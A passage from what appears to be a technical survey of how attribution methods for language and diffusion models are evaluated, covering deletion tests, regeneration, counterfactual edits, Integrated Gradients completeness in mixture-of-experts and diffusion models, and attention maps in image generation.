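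$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the predicted position through all layers, weighted by the size of the information passed on. As described earlier, $S_i$ is the curvature of the log-probability, and $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that masking the token causes. Soft-NC also measures how much the next-token distribution changes when information is removed, so $D_i$ is close to a one-token version of Soft-NC.

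HETA's reported results are far above those of every competitor. On LongRA with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, its Soft-NC is 10.3, compared with 1.68 for ReAGent. But Zhao and Shan had reported a Soft-NC of 5.477 for ReAGent on the same model and task.

The other baselines in that comparison have a more serious problem. For ContextCite on GPT-J, Pramanik and colleagues list 1.42, 0.03, 1.46, −0.22, 0.49 and −0.08. These are Zhao and Shan's results for gradient times input, averaged over six models and rounded. Four more rows also match Zhao and Shan's averages when rounded, three of them under another method's name. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the rows cannot be used as measurements of those methods on GPT-J.

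A separate test of HETA measures how much more attribution falls on the passage that contains the answer than on an unrelated story. The score cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet the paper reports values as high as 5.10 for HETA. The paper therefore provides no sound basis for ranking HETA above other methods, even if masking gave it no advantage.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. The method adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and records how far the probability of the prediction falls. It limits the noise to the largest amount that leaves the prediction unchanged whichever token receives it. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested it with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which also disturb embeddings. Noiser had the best average on all three tasks, and occlusion came second on two of them. On LongRA, Noiser scored 5.07 and occlusion 3.01,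 compared with 2.58 for DeepLIFT, the best of the gradient-based methods. LIME, which also masks tokens, scored 0.48, so masking is not enough for a good result.

ReAGent's replacements, which RoBERTa suggests, differ more from the test's zeroed embeddings. When Zhao and Shan used random tokens instead, Soft-NC rose on all six models, for example from 5.105 to 8.173 on the larger GPT-2. Random tokens may disrupt a text in a way more similar to zeroed embeddings. But the random version also ran for thousands of steps instead of a few hundred, which may have improved its scores.

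Huang and Chan write that Value Zeroing should in theory be the best possible method when a deletion test measures the fall in probability. This holds when the test removes one token but not when it removes several, because Value Zeroing, like occlusion, misses words that can substitute for each other.

Whatever its cause, such an advantage makes the comparison with gradient methods less fair, although a masking method's scores can still accurately describe the effects of masking. A better comparison would use a removal operator that none of the methods used to compute its scores, or at least report results for several operators, as Basu and Chakraborty do for classification.

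### What a fixed prefix hides

In LongRA, the tested word is the first thing the model generates. For later tokens in a response, the result depends on how the test treats the tokens already generated. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues score and perturb all previous tokens, including those the model generated. Their WikiBio results are therefore about predicting each next token, and an attribution can do well by ranking the last few generated words first.

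Someone who wants to test an attribution of the prompt would instead disturb only the prompt and keep the prefix. But then the model can read a fact again in its own response, as it could with the year of birth. Suppose a prompt mentions twenty lockers and contains the clue that a parcel is in locker 7. The model responds, "The parcel is in locker 7, so open locker 7." These numbers are invented:

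| Measurement | Full prompt | Clue deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first "7" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the last "7", given the original prefix | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Share of new responses that end with "7" | 93% | 5% |

In a deletion test, removing the clue lowers the probability of the last "7" by only 0.02, so an attribution that correctly ranks the clue first looks unfaithful. If the model wrote a new response without the clue, it would rarely name locker 7.

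Testing the probability of the whole original response solves the problem in this example. The log-probability falls by 2.97, and 2.94 of that comes from the first "7". The deletion tests for CAGE and DeltaTrace also keep the original response fixed. For a long response, however, the total does not isolate the final answer, which is also a drawback of DeltaTrace's scores.

### Generating a new response

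Only a test that generates new text can show what the model would have written, though such tests have drawbacks too. The locker example supports Nguyen's view that what the model would have written is a separate question.

Measuring the effect of a deletion by generating new responses is noisy if the model samples its tokens. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the share of responses with a certain answer from 60% to 50%. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 responses to each version of the prompt. Scoring a fixed response takes one forward pass for each version.

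New responses also vary in wording, so the test needs a method for comparing texts. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, show how much the choice of method matters. They gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a short biography based only on those facts. Each attribution method then selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The models wrote new biographies from the selected facts alone and from the remaining facts alone. The score is how much better the original sentence was preserved in the biographies based on the selected facts than in those based on the remaining facts.

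Rezaee and colleagues measured survival in three ways. A separate model judged whether the new text implies the original sentence, or another model compared the meanings of sentences numerically. The third measure was the probability of the original sentence, which requires no new text. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three random seeds where the measure involves new text:

| How the facts were selected | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
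|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, using generated text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI, a small network trained to predict influence | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words between facts and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching does worse than Llama's own explanation on implication, but much better than every other method on probability. The standard deviations across seeds are at most 0.011, so random variation between seeds does not explain the change.

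Rezaee and colleagues consider implication the best measure and say that testing probability-based methods on probabilities is circular. The objection is fair, but a probability-based version of LIME also did better than their own method, ESCI, on implication (0.149 against 0.108).

All three columns are harder to interpret because the methods select different numbers of facts. Each method selects every fact with a positive score. A method that selected all the facts would leave the full prompt when the selected facts are kept and nothing when they are removed, so it would probably get an excellent result. Random selection chose few facts, which may explain its negative results. Huang and Chan found the same imbalance in the soft tests.

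A model can also answer from what it learned in training. After the facts that ESCI selected were removed, the implication score for the original sentence was still 0.512. Rezaee and colleagues attribute such high scores to this learned knowledge. If a model learned someone's birthplace in training, deleting it from the prompt may not change the output, even if the model originally took the birthplace from the prompt. The score may also be high because the measure ignores the judgement "neither implied nor contradicted", so a new biography that does not mention the birthplace can score around 0.5.

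### Counterfactual replacements

Regeneration does not prevent off-distribution inputs, because the test still removes words from the prompt. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace words with text that another language model writes to change the prediction:

1. Train the second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label.
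2. Compute an attribution for the prediction and mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps to fit the class that the original model considered second most likely.
4. If the prediction does not change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An attribution does better if fewer masked tokens are enough to change the prediction.

To check how natural the edited texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable each text was to the model under test. They counted it as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original film reviews. These are the shares for Gemma-2b, a small language model, when gradients chose the tokens to replace:

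| Replacement | General-purpose Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Editors (three models) | 1.4% to 8.3% | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 0.3% |
| Hiding tokens from attention | 80.9% | 0.1% |
| "Mask" token | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| "Unknown" token | 97.5% | 0.6% |

The editors made a large difference for the general-purpose model. The fine-tuned model's figures were low probably because fine-tuning for classification made it worse at detecting unusual text. They do not show that its altered inputs were natural, since a review full of "mask" tokens is equally strange whichever model processes it.

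Few attribution methods did well on this test. On short film reviews, with the general-purpose model and one of the editors, occlusion had to mask 40.8% of tokens on average, compared with 44.8% for a random ranking and 44.7% for Integrated Gradients. On news topics, no method consistently beat random. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed Integrated Gradients with only five points on its path, which is too few for many models.

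An editor can add evidence as well as remove it. If it fills a gap with "not", the prediction may change even though the original word in that position had little influence. The test then measures where new words have the most effect, which can differ from where the original words mattered.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, where another label can serve as the editor's target. For a long response, the editor would need an alternative response as its target, and there is no obvious one. Editing the prompt would also leave the fixed-prefix problem unsolved unless the model then generated a new response.

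### Completeness and deletion in a mixture-of-experts model

Completeness can be checked without removing any words, but Nguyen found that this check can disagree with the deletion test. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few subnetworks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router can switch to different experts. The output then jumps, and the gradient on either side does not include the jump.

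A function of one feature shows the effect. Let $f(t) = t$ below 0.5 and $f(t) = t + 1$ from 0.5 upwards. The output rises by 2 between the baseline, 0, and the input, 1. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 and misses half the change, even if the analyst adds more integration points. If the analyst instead freezes the choice of expert made at the input, the function is $t + 1$ everywhere and the output rises by 1. The score then accounts for the whole change, but for a model that cannot switch experts.

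Nguyen measured the missing part, or residual, as a share of the total change in the output of OLMoE-1B-7B. These are medians over 60 questions:

| Points on the path | Router free to switch | Router frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 200 points, freezing lowered the residual on 57 of the 60 questions. The code recovered the exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. Results were similar on two other mixture-of-experts models, where freezing also did not bring the residual close to zero.

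The incomplete attributions still did well on perturbation tests. Their rankings beat random orders on 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and on 78% in an insertion test. Completeness was a poor guide to how well a ranking would do, since larger residuals were only weakly correlated with worse results (rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

Nguyen overstates the result in calling these rankings correct, because beating random orders is weak evidence. The features included the generated prefix and the first token of the text, which receives much of the attention. Deleting that token may disrupt the model whatever the question, so the rankings could have beaten random orders partly by finding tokens whose removal damages any output.

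Nguyen also notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes a complete method. This does not make the scores useful, since the theorem also does not apply to random scores, which are incomplete too and contain no information about the model. The theorem concerns how the output responds to small changes near the input. The evidence for Nguyen's rankings comes from the deletion and insertion results, which do not test this.

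## Attribution in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of mask tokens and fills it in over many rounds, so the analyst has to choose which round to explain as well as which words. The order in which tokens can influence one another is also not fixed, unlike in a left-to-right model, where a token can influence only the tokens generated after it.

### How masked diffusion generates text

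In the most common kind, masked diffusion, training hides each token of a text with some probability and teaches the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. That probability is itself a random number between 0 and 1, so the model sees everything from nearly complete texts to nearly empty ones. *TRACESTEER* (2026) describes how such a model then generates a response:

1. Place a mask at every position of the response, after the prompt.
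2. Run the model once to predict the token at every masked position.
3. Reveal the predictions in which the model is most confident, and leave the other positions masked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

Each round is a denoising step. With the prompt "The capital of France is" and a response of five tokens, generation might go like this, with ▢ for a mask:

| Denoising steps completed | Response |
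|---|---|
| 0 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | Paris ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 2 | Paris ▢ ▢ ▢ Seine |
| 3 | Paris , ▢ the Seine |
| 4 | Paris , on the Seine |

In a left-to-right model, step 4 always writes the fourth token, but in a diffusion model the step number shows only how far generation has progressed (*TraceQuery*, 2026). Attention usually runs in both directions, so "Seine" can help determine the words before it. Steerling-8B is a partial exception. Madsen and colleagues divide its text into blocks, and tokens attend in both directions within a block but only backwards to earlier blocks. This lets the model reuse earlier computation, as left-to-right models do.

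There are also many intermediate states to explain. Every step produces a prediction for every masked position, so "Paris" can be the model's top prediction for several steps before it appears in the response.

### Three questions about one answer

Nguyen uses the same prompt to separate three questions. In each case, a removal test should change only the features that can receive a score, then measure the quantity that the attribution explained:

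| Question | Change | Hold fixed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped one intermediate state? | Mask prompt tokens or tokens revealed earlier | The rest of that state | Log-probability of the tokens revealed next |
| Which denoising step settled on "Paris"? | Skip or disturb one step, then run the later steps | The prompt and the settings of the other steps | Change in the log-probability of the final text |
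| Which prompt words led to the final text? | Mask prompt words | The original final text | Its log-probability over the whole process |

Explaining an intermediate state is most like explaining a next token. When the model reveals "Seine" in the example, the eligible features are the five prompt words and "Paris", and measuring the effect of masking any one of them takes one forward pass. "Paris" would probably score highest.

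The question about steps is harder to test. If an analyst stops the model from revealing "Paris" at the first step, the model will probably reveal it at the second and finish with the same text. The first step then scores zero, for the same reason that occlusion gives zero to features that can substitute for each other.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) shows that delaying a diffusion model's verdict for long enough can lower its accuracy. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, judged whether 500 real-world claims were true, given evidence in the prompt, and wrote a short justification. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then kept the verdict masked until the model had revealed a set share of the other tokens. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay, 86.6% when the share was 25%, and 71.9% when it was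 90%. Much of the first quarter of the revealed tokens was formatting, which may be why the short delay didn't lower accuracy.

The model often reached the right verdict early and changed it as the justification grew. When Devasier forced a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification for it in 56% of cases. When the model had to choose a verdict based on these corrupted justifications, its accuracy was only 57.3%. The verdict and justification therefore influenced each other, which cannot happen in a single left-to-right response. These results are averages over many claims, so they do not show which step determined any one answer.

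*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) splices an internal state into the model at one denoising step and measures how much this raises the log-probability of the correct answer at later steps. In LLaDA-8B, the effect was strongest at about the first or second of eight steps, averaged over only eight facts.

### Estimating the probability of the final text

Attributing a response to words in the prompt requires the probability of the final text, which a left-to-right model computes in one forward pass. A diffusion model can produce the same text by revealing its tokens in many different orders, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them. *See Every Block Once* (2026) puts the number of orders for $L$ tokens at about $L!$, or roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for a 20-token response.

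Researchers therefore use a lower bound. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a version that picks a number $l$ between 1 and $L$ at random, hides $l$ random tokens of the response $y$, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l} \sum_{i \text{ hidden}} \log p(y_i \mid x, \text{visible tokens})\right].$$

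Suppose the response is just "Paris" and a full stop. With both hidden, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the full stop 0.5. Once the other token is visible, these rise to 0.9 and 0.6. Revealing "Paris" first gives the text a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and revealing the full stop first gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If both orders are equally likely, the exact probability is 0.465, and its logarithm is −0.77. The bound has three possible draws:

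| Hidden tokens | Chance | Result of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | log 0.8 + log 0.5 = −0.92 |
| "Paris" | 1/4 | 2 log 0.9 = −0.21 |
| Full stop | 1/4 | 2 log 0.6 = −1.02 |

Their weighted average is also −0.77, so the bound is very tight here. *Principled RL* reports that it is tight in practice too, and *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) calls the gap negligible for a well-trained model. Noise is the larger problem, since a single draw can be anywhere from −0.21 to −1.02. If masking a prompt word lowers the log-probability by 0.1, measuring that drop with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 draws for each version of the prompt. Using the same hidden positions for both versions should reduce the number of draws, because some of the noise cancels.

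*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that accurate estimates need at least 256 sampled points. At that rate, masking each word of a 20-word prompt in turn takes over 5,000 forward passes, compared with 21 for a left-to-right model. A deletion test that uses too few samples may rank two attributions by chance.

The bound also averages over random orders, whereas a model that reveals its most confident predictions first follows a particular order. An analyst can avoid the sampling by keeping the original order and multiplying together each token's probability at the step that revealed it. In the example, this gives exactly 0.48 if "Paris" came first. This method takes one forward pass per denoising step, but it assumes that the altered prompt would have led to the same order.

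### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, avoid the problem by explaining one denoising step at a time. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), applies Integrated Gradients to the activations of a chosen layer. Let $X_t$ be the partly masked response at step $t$ and $C$ the prompt. The target score is

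$$F_t = \sum_{i} m_i \log p_t(y_i),$$

where $p_t(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives token $y_i$ at its position in the response, and $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens to be scored and 0 for the rest. By default, those are the tokens that the model has already revealed.

The baseline masks the whole prompt and keeps $X_t$ unchanged. If $a$ and $a'$ are the layer's activations with the real and the masked prompt, the attribution is

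$$(a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

and a token's score is the sum over the numbers at its position. Completeness then holds for that layer and step:

$$\sum_{\text{all positions}} \text{score} = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \text{masked prompt}).$$

The sum covers the response as well as the prompt. Masking the prompt also changes the activations at response positions, because attention has carried information from the prompt to them. In a deep layer, those positions may receive most of the total. In an example from Aswal and Hudelot, the prompt's scores are largest in the early layers and shrink with depth. This may only mean that the information has moved to response positions, not that the later layers depend on it less.

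The default score is also odd because the revealed tokens stay visible in $X_t$, so the model receives "Paris" as input at the same position where DLIG measures the probability of "Paris". Masked diffusion training normally computes its loss only at masked positions, so the model isn't directly trained to predict tokens at visible ones. In one of Aswal and Hudelot's checks, the model's top prediction matched the visible token only 79% of the time.

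### What DLIG found in DiffuGPT-M

All the experiments used DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter masked diffusion model adapted from GPT-2. On the word-sense task, the model had to determine whether a given word had the same meaning in two sentences. It usually output "Yes", so it was right in 90.8% of cases where the meaning was the same but only 36.4% of cases where it differed.

Aswal and Hudelot asked whether "Yes" and "No" answers draw on the prompt at different depths. They rejected the idea because the average attribution depth in the 24-layer network was 7.017 for "Yes" and 7.014 for "No". The answers did differ in timing, with the model already confident in its "Yes" answers at the first denoising step. That finding came from the model's probabilities. DLIG could not have produced it, because 93% of the examples had no attribution at the first step, when the answer was still masked.

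The multi-hop task used made-up facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus". The model had to follow a chain of two to five of these facts, mixed with irrelevant ones, to choose between two options. Aswal and Hudelot subtracted the scores for the wrong option from those for the right one and measured the share of positive scores that fell on the correct chain. When the model answered correctly, the share was 15 percentage points above chance, while randomly chosen facts reached 7.5 points only about 5% of the time. When the model chose the wrong option, the share was still 13.8 points above chance.

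They conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly, so its errors come from how it uses them. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the analysis counted only 69 answers as failures and left out another 145 that named the wrong subject or an option that wasn't offered. The model may have failed to find the right facts in those excluded cases.

A third task was to fill in the missing middle sentence of a story. Aswal and Hudelot correlated the total attribution on the surrounding sentences with the quality of the generated sentence. The correlation was 0.013 when they used DLIG to explain the model's own sentence and 0.197 when they used it to explain the original human one. They suspect the second figure is higher only because good generated sentences resemble the original.

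Aswal and Hudelot report no removal test. They checked completeness on 72 combinations of layer and step from one short generation, where the error was at most 0.8% with 1,000 points on the path. Their experiments used 12 points. They say the error was acceptable there too, but the detailed check covers only 200 points and above. These checks don't show that the highest-scored words matter most, and they describe DLIG's outputs as hypotheses to confirm by intervention. An easy basic test would be to mask the highest-scored prompt words while keeping $X_t$ the same, and see whether $F_t$ falls further than it does for random words.

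### Effects that cross steps

Even a perfect result on that test would apply to only one step. Suppose the model has already revealed "Paris" and now gives "Seine" a probability of 0.40, which falls only to 0.38 when the prompt is masked. Completeness requires the attributions at this step to sum to the change in the log-probability of "Seine", which is about 0.05. The prompt's main contribution was to make the model write "Paris", but these attributions miss it because "Paris" is in both the input and the baseline. This is the fixed-prefix problem again, except that the fixed tokens are now on both sides of the token being explained.

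Adding up DLIG's scores over all steps does not fix this. A token that appears at step 1 counts again at every later step, so early tokens dominate the sum. Counting each token only at the step that reveals it would be more meaningful, since the total would measure the prompt's effect on the text's probability along the original order. But that total would still omit the prompt's effect on the order itself and on which tokens the model could read.

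### Completeness on Steerling-8B

Nguyen measured how far ordinary Integrated Gradients falls short of completeness on Steerling-8B. These are the missing parts as a share of the change in output, with the number of points on the integration path, not of denoising steps:

| Points on the path | Base model | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
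| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | – | 24% |
| 1,024 | – | 15% |
| 2,048 | – | 13% |

The error on Steerling mostly shrinks as the number of points grows, unlike the error on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Nguyen links the difference to how each model generates text. OLMoE can switch experts along the path, but Steerling sets the order for revealing tokens during generation, and computing the attribution doesn't change that order.

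Nguyen acknowledges that the comparison cannot show that diffusion is the reason, because the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data. A left-to-right model without experts would be a useful control because it has no router to switch, so its error might shrink in the same way. The freezing experiment on OLMoE is much better evidence about routing because it changed only one thing.

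Nor are Steerling's errors small. Even with 2,048 points, 13% is well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues advised.

### Masks as a normal input

Nguyen's set-up used all-zero embeddings as the baseline, although Madsen and colleagues, who include Nguyen, recommend the mask embedding for this model. They argue that it meets the validity condition because the model was trained on masked text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses masks when it damages prompts to find where LLaDA-8B looks up facts, whereas earlier work on left-to-right models used random noise.

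Masking words has a real advantage over deleting them or inserting end-of-text markers, because the model was trained on masked text. Integrated Gradients keeps only part of this advantage. The model was trained on both ends of the path from the mask to the real token, but the points between them match no token, which is the usual difficulty with using the method on text. Madsen and colleagues write that the path passes through states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its ends. Masking a word outright avoids this problem.

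The position of the masks also matters. Training on whole texts puts them anywhere, but later training on prompts and responses often masks only the response, as in the formula for the lower bound. Prompts are then complete both in training and at the start of generation. DLIG's baseline masks every prompt word and leaves part of the answer visible, so it may be much further from the training data than an ordinary text with a few masks. Deletion tests probably suffer less from off-distribution inputs on diffusion models than on left-to-right models, though none of these experiments measures the difference.

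### Maps of words in generated images

Diffusion became popular for images before text. In an image model, the prompt guides each denoising step. Attribution usually means finding which parts of the picture each word influenced, so every pair of word and pixel gets a score.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, considered the classical methods and rejected them. Gradients would need a backward pass for every pixel through all the steps, and even small changes to the input produced a very different image. They used cross-attention instead, the layers in which each patch of the image divides its attention among the words of the prompt. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges these weights to the size of the image and adds them up:

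$$D_k(u, v) = \sum_{\text{steps}}\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}} A_k(u, v),$$

where $A_k(u, v)$ is the attention that the point $(u, v)$ gives to word $k$. For "monkey with hat walking", this produces one map for "monkey", one for "hat" and one for "walking".

To evaluate the maps, Tang and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and outlined the object for each noun by hand. They kept the part of each map above 40% of its maximum and measured the area shared with the outline as a percentage of the area that either covers. These are the averages for 100 realistic prompts:

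| Method | 80 common object types | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO, which learns without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlined objects | 78.6 | 71.6 |

People also rated how well the maps reflected words of all kinds. Excluding words too abstract to judge, the average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5, depending on the part of speech.

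Both evaluations measure plausibility, because a word may also affect the image outside its own object. Tang and colleagues found that changing only an adjective, with the layout fixed, changed the whole image. The maps for descriptive adjectives also spread far beyond the noun's object. This agreement between the maps and the adjectives' effects is better evidence of faithfulness than the overlap scores, although it comes from a few constructed prompts.

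### Later maps and a removal test

Most methods that followed DAAM are also judged by how well their maps outline objects. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) builds maps from the outputs of attention layers instead of the weights, in newer, transformer-based image models. Its maps are sharper and outlined objects better than 11 other methods did. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) extends cross-attention maps to models that process text and image in the same attention layers, and corrects the maps with an estimate of likelihood.

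*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) averages attention maps from only the heads most relevant to a concept. On 100 images of animals, the 30 most relevant of 128 heads scored 0.777 for overlap with outlines drawn by another model, compared with 0.754 for DAAM. The gain is fragile, because 20 heads scored 0.700 and 40 scored 0.741, both below DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same images. Their most useful result is a single case in which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". Heads related to animals highlighted the animal, and heads related to electronics highlighted the computer mouse.

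If any of these maps is summed over the steps, it no longer shows when a word had its effect. *D-Fusion* (2025) found that attention maps are imprecise in the early steps, locate objects in the middle ones and focus on details such as a cat's face at the end. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore displays DAAM's maps step by step. Gradients are also more practical at a single step, because passing them back through many steps can make them unstable. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) avoids this when it uses gradients to score parts of the network.

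A removal test for prompt words has to generate a new image. *Follow the Flow* (2025) first runs the whole prompt through the text encoder, the network that turns words into numbers for the image model. It then keeps the encoded versions of a few chosen tokens, replaces the rest with padding, generates an image and uses another model to describe it. The word "pelican" consists of three tokens, "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. A map for "pe" could still cover the bird, since an image patch can attend to a token that contributes little to the patch's content. The test can miss a token that affects the image only in combination with others, because that token may produce nothing recognisable alone.
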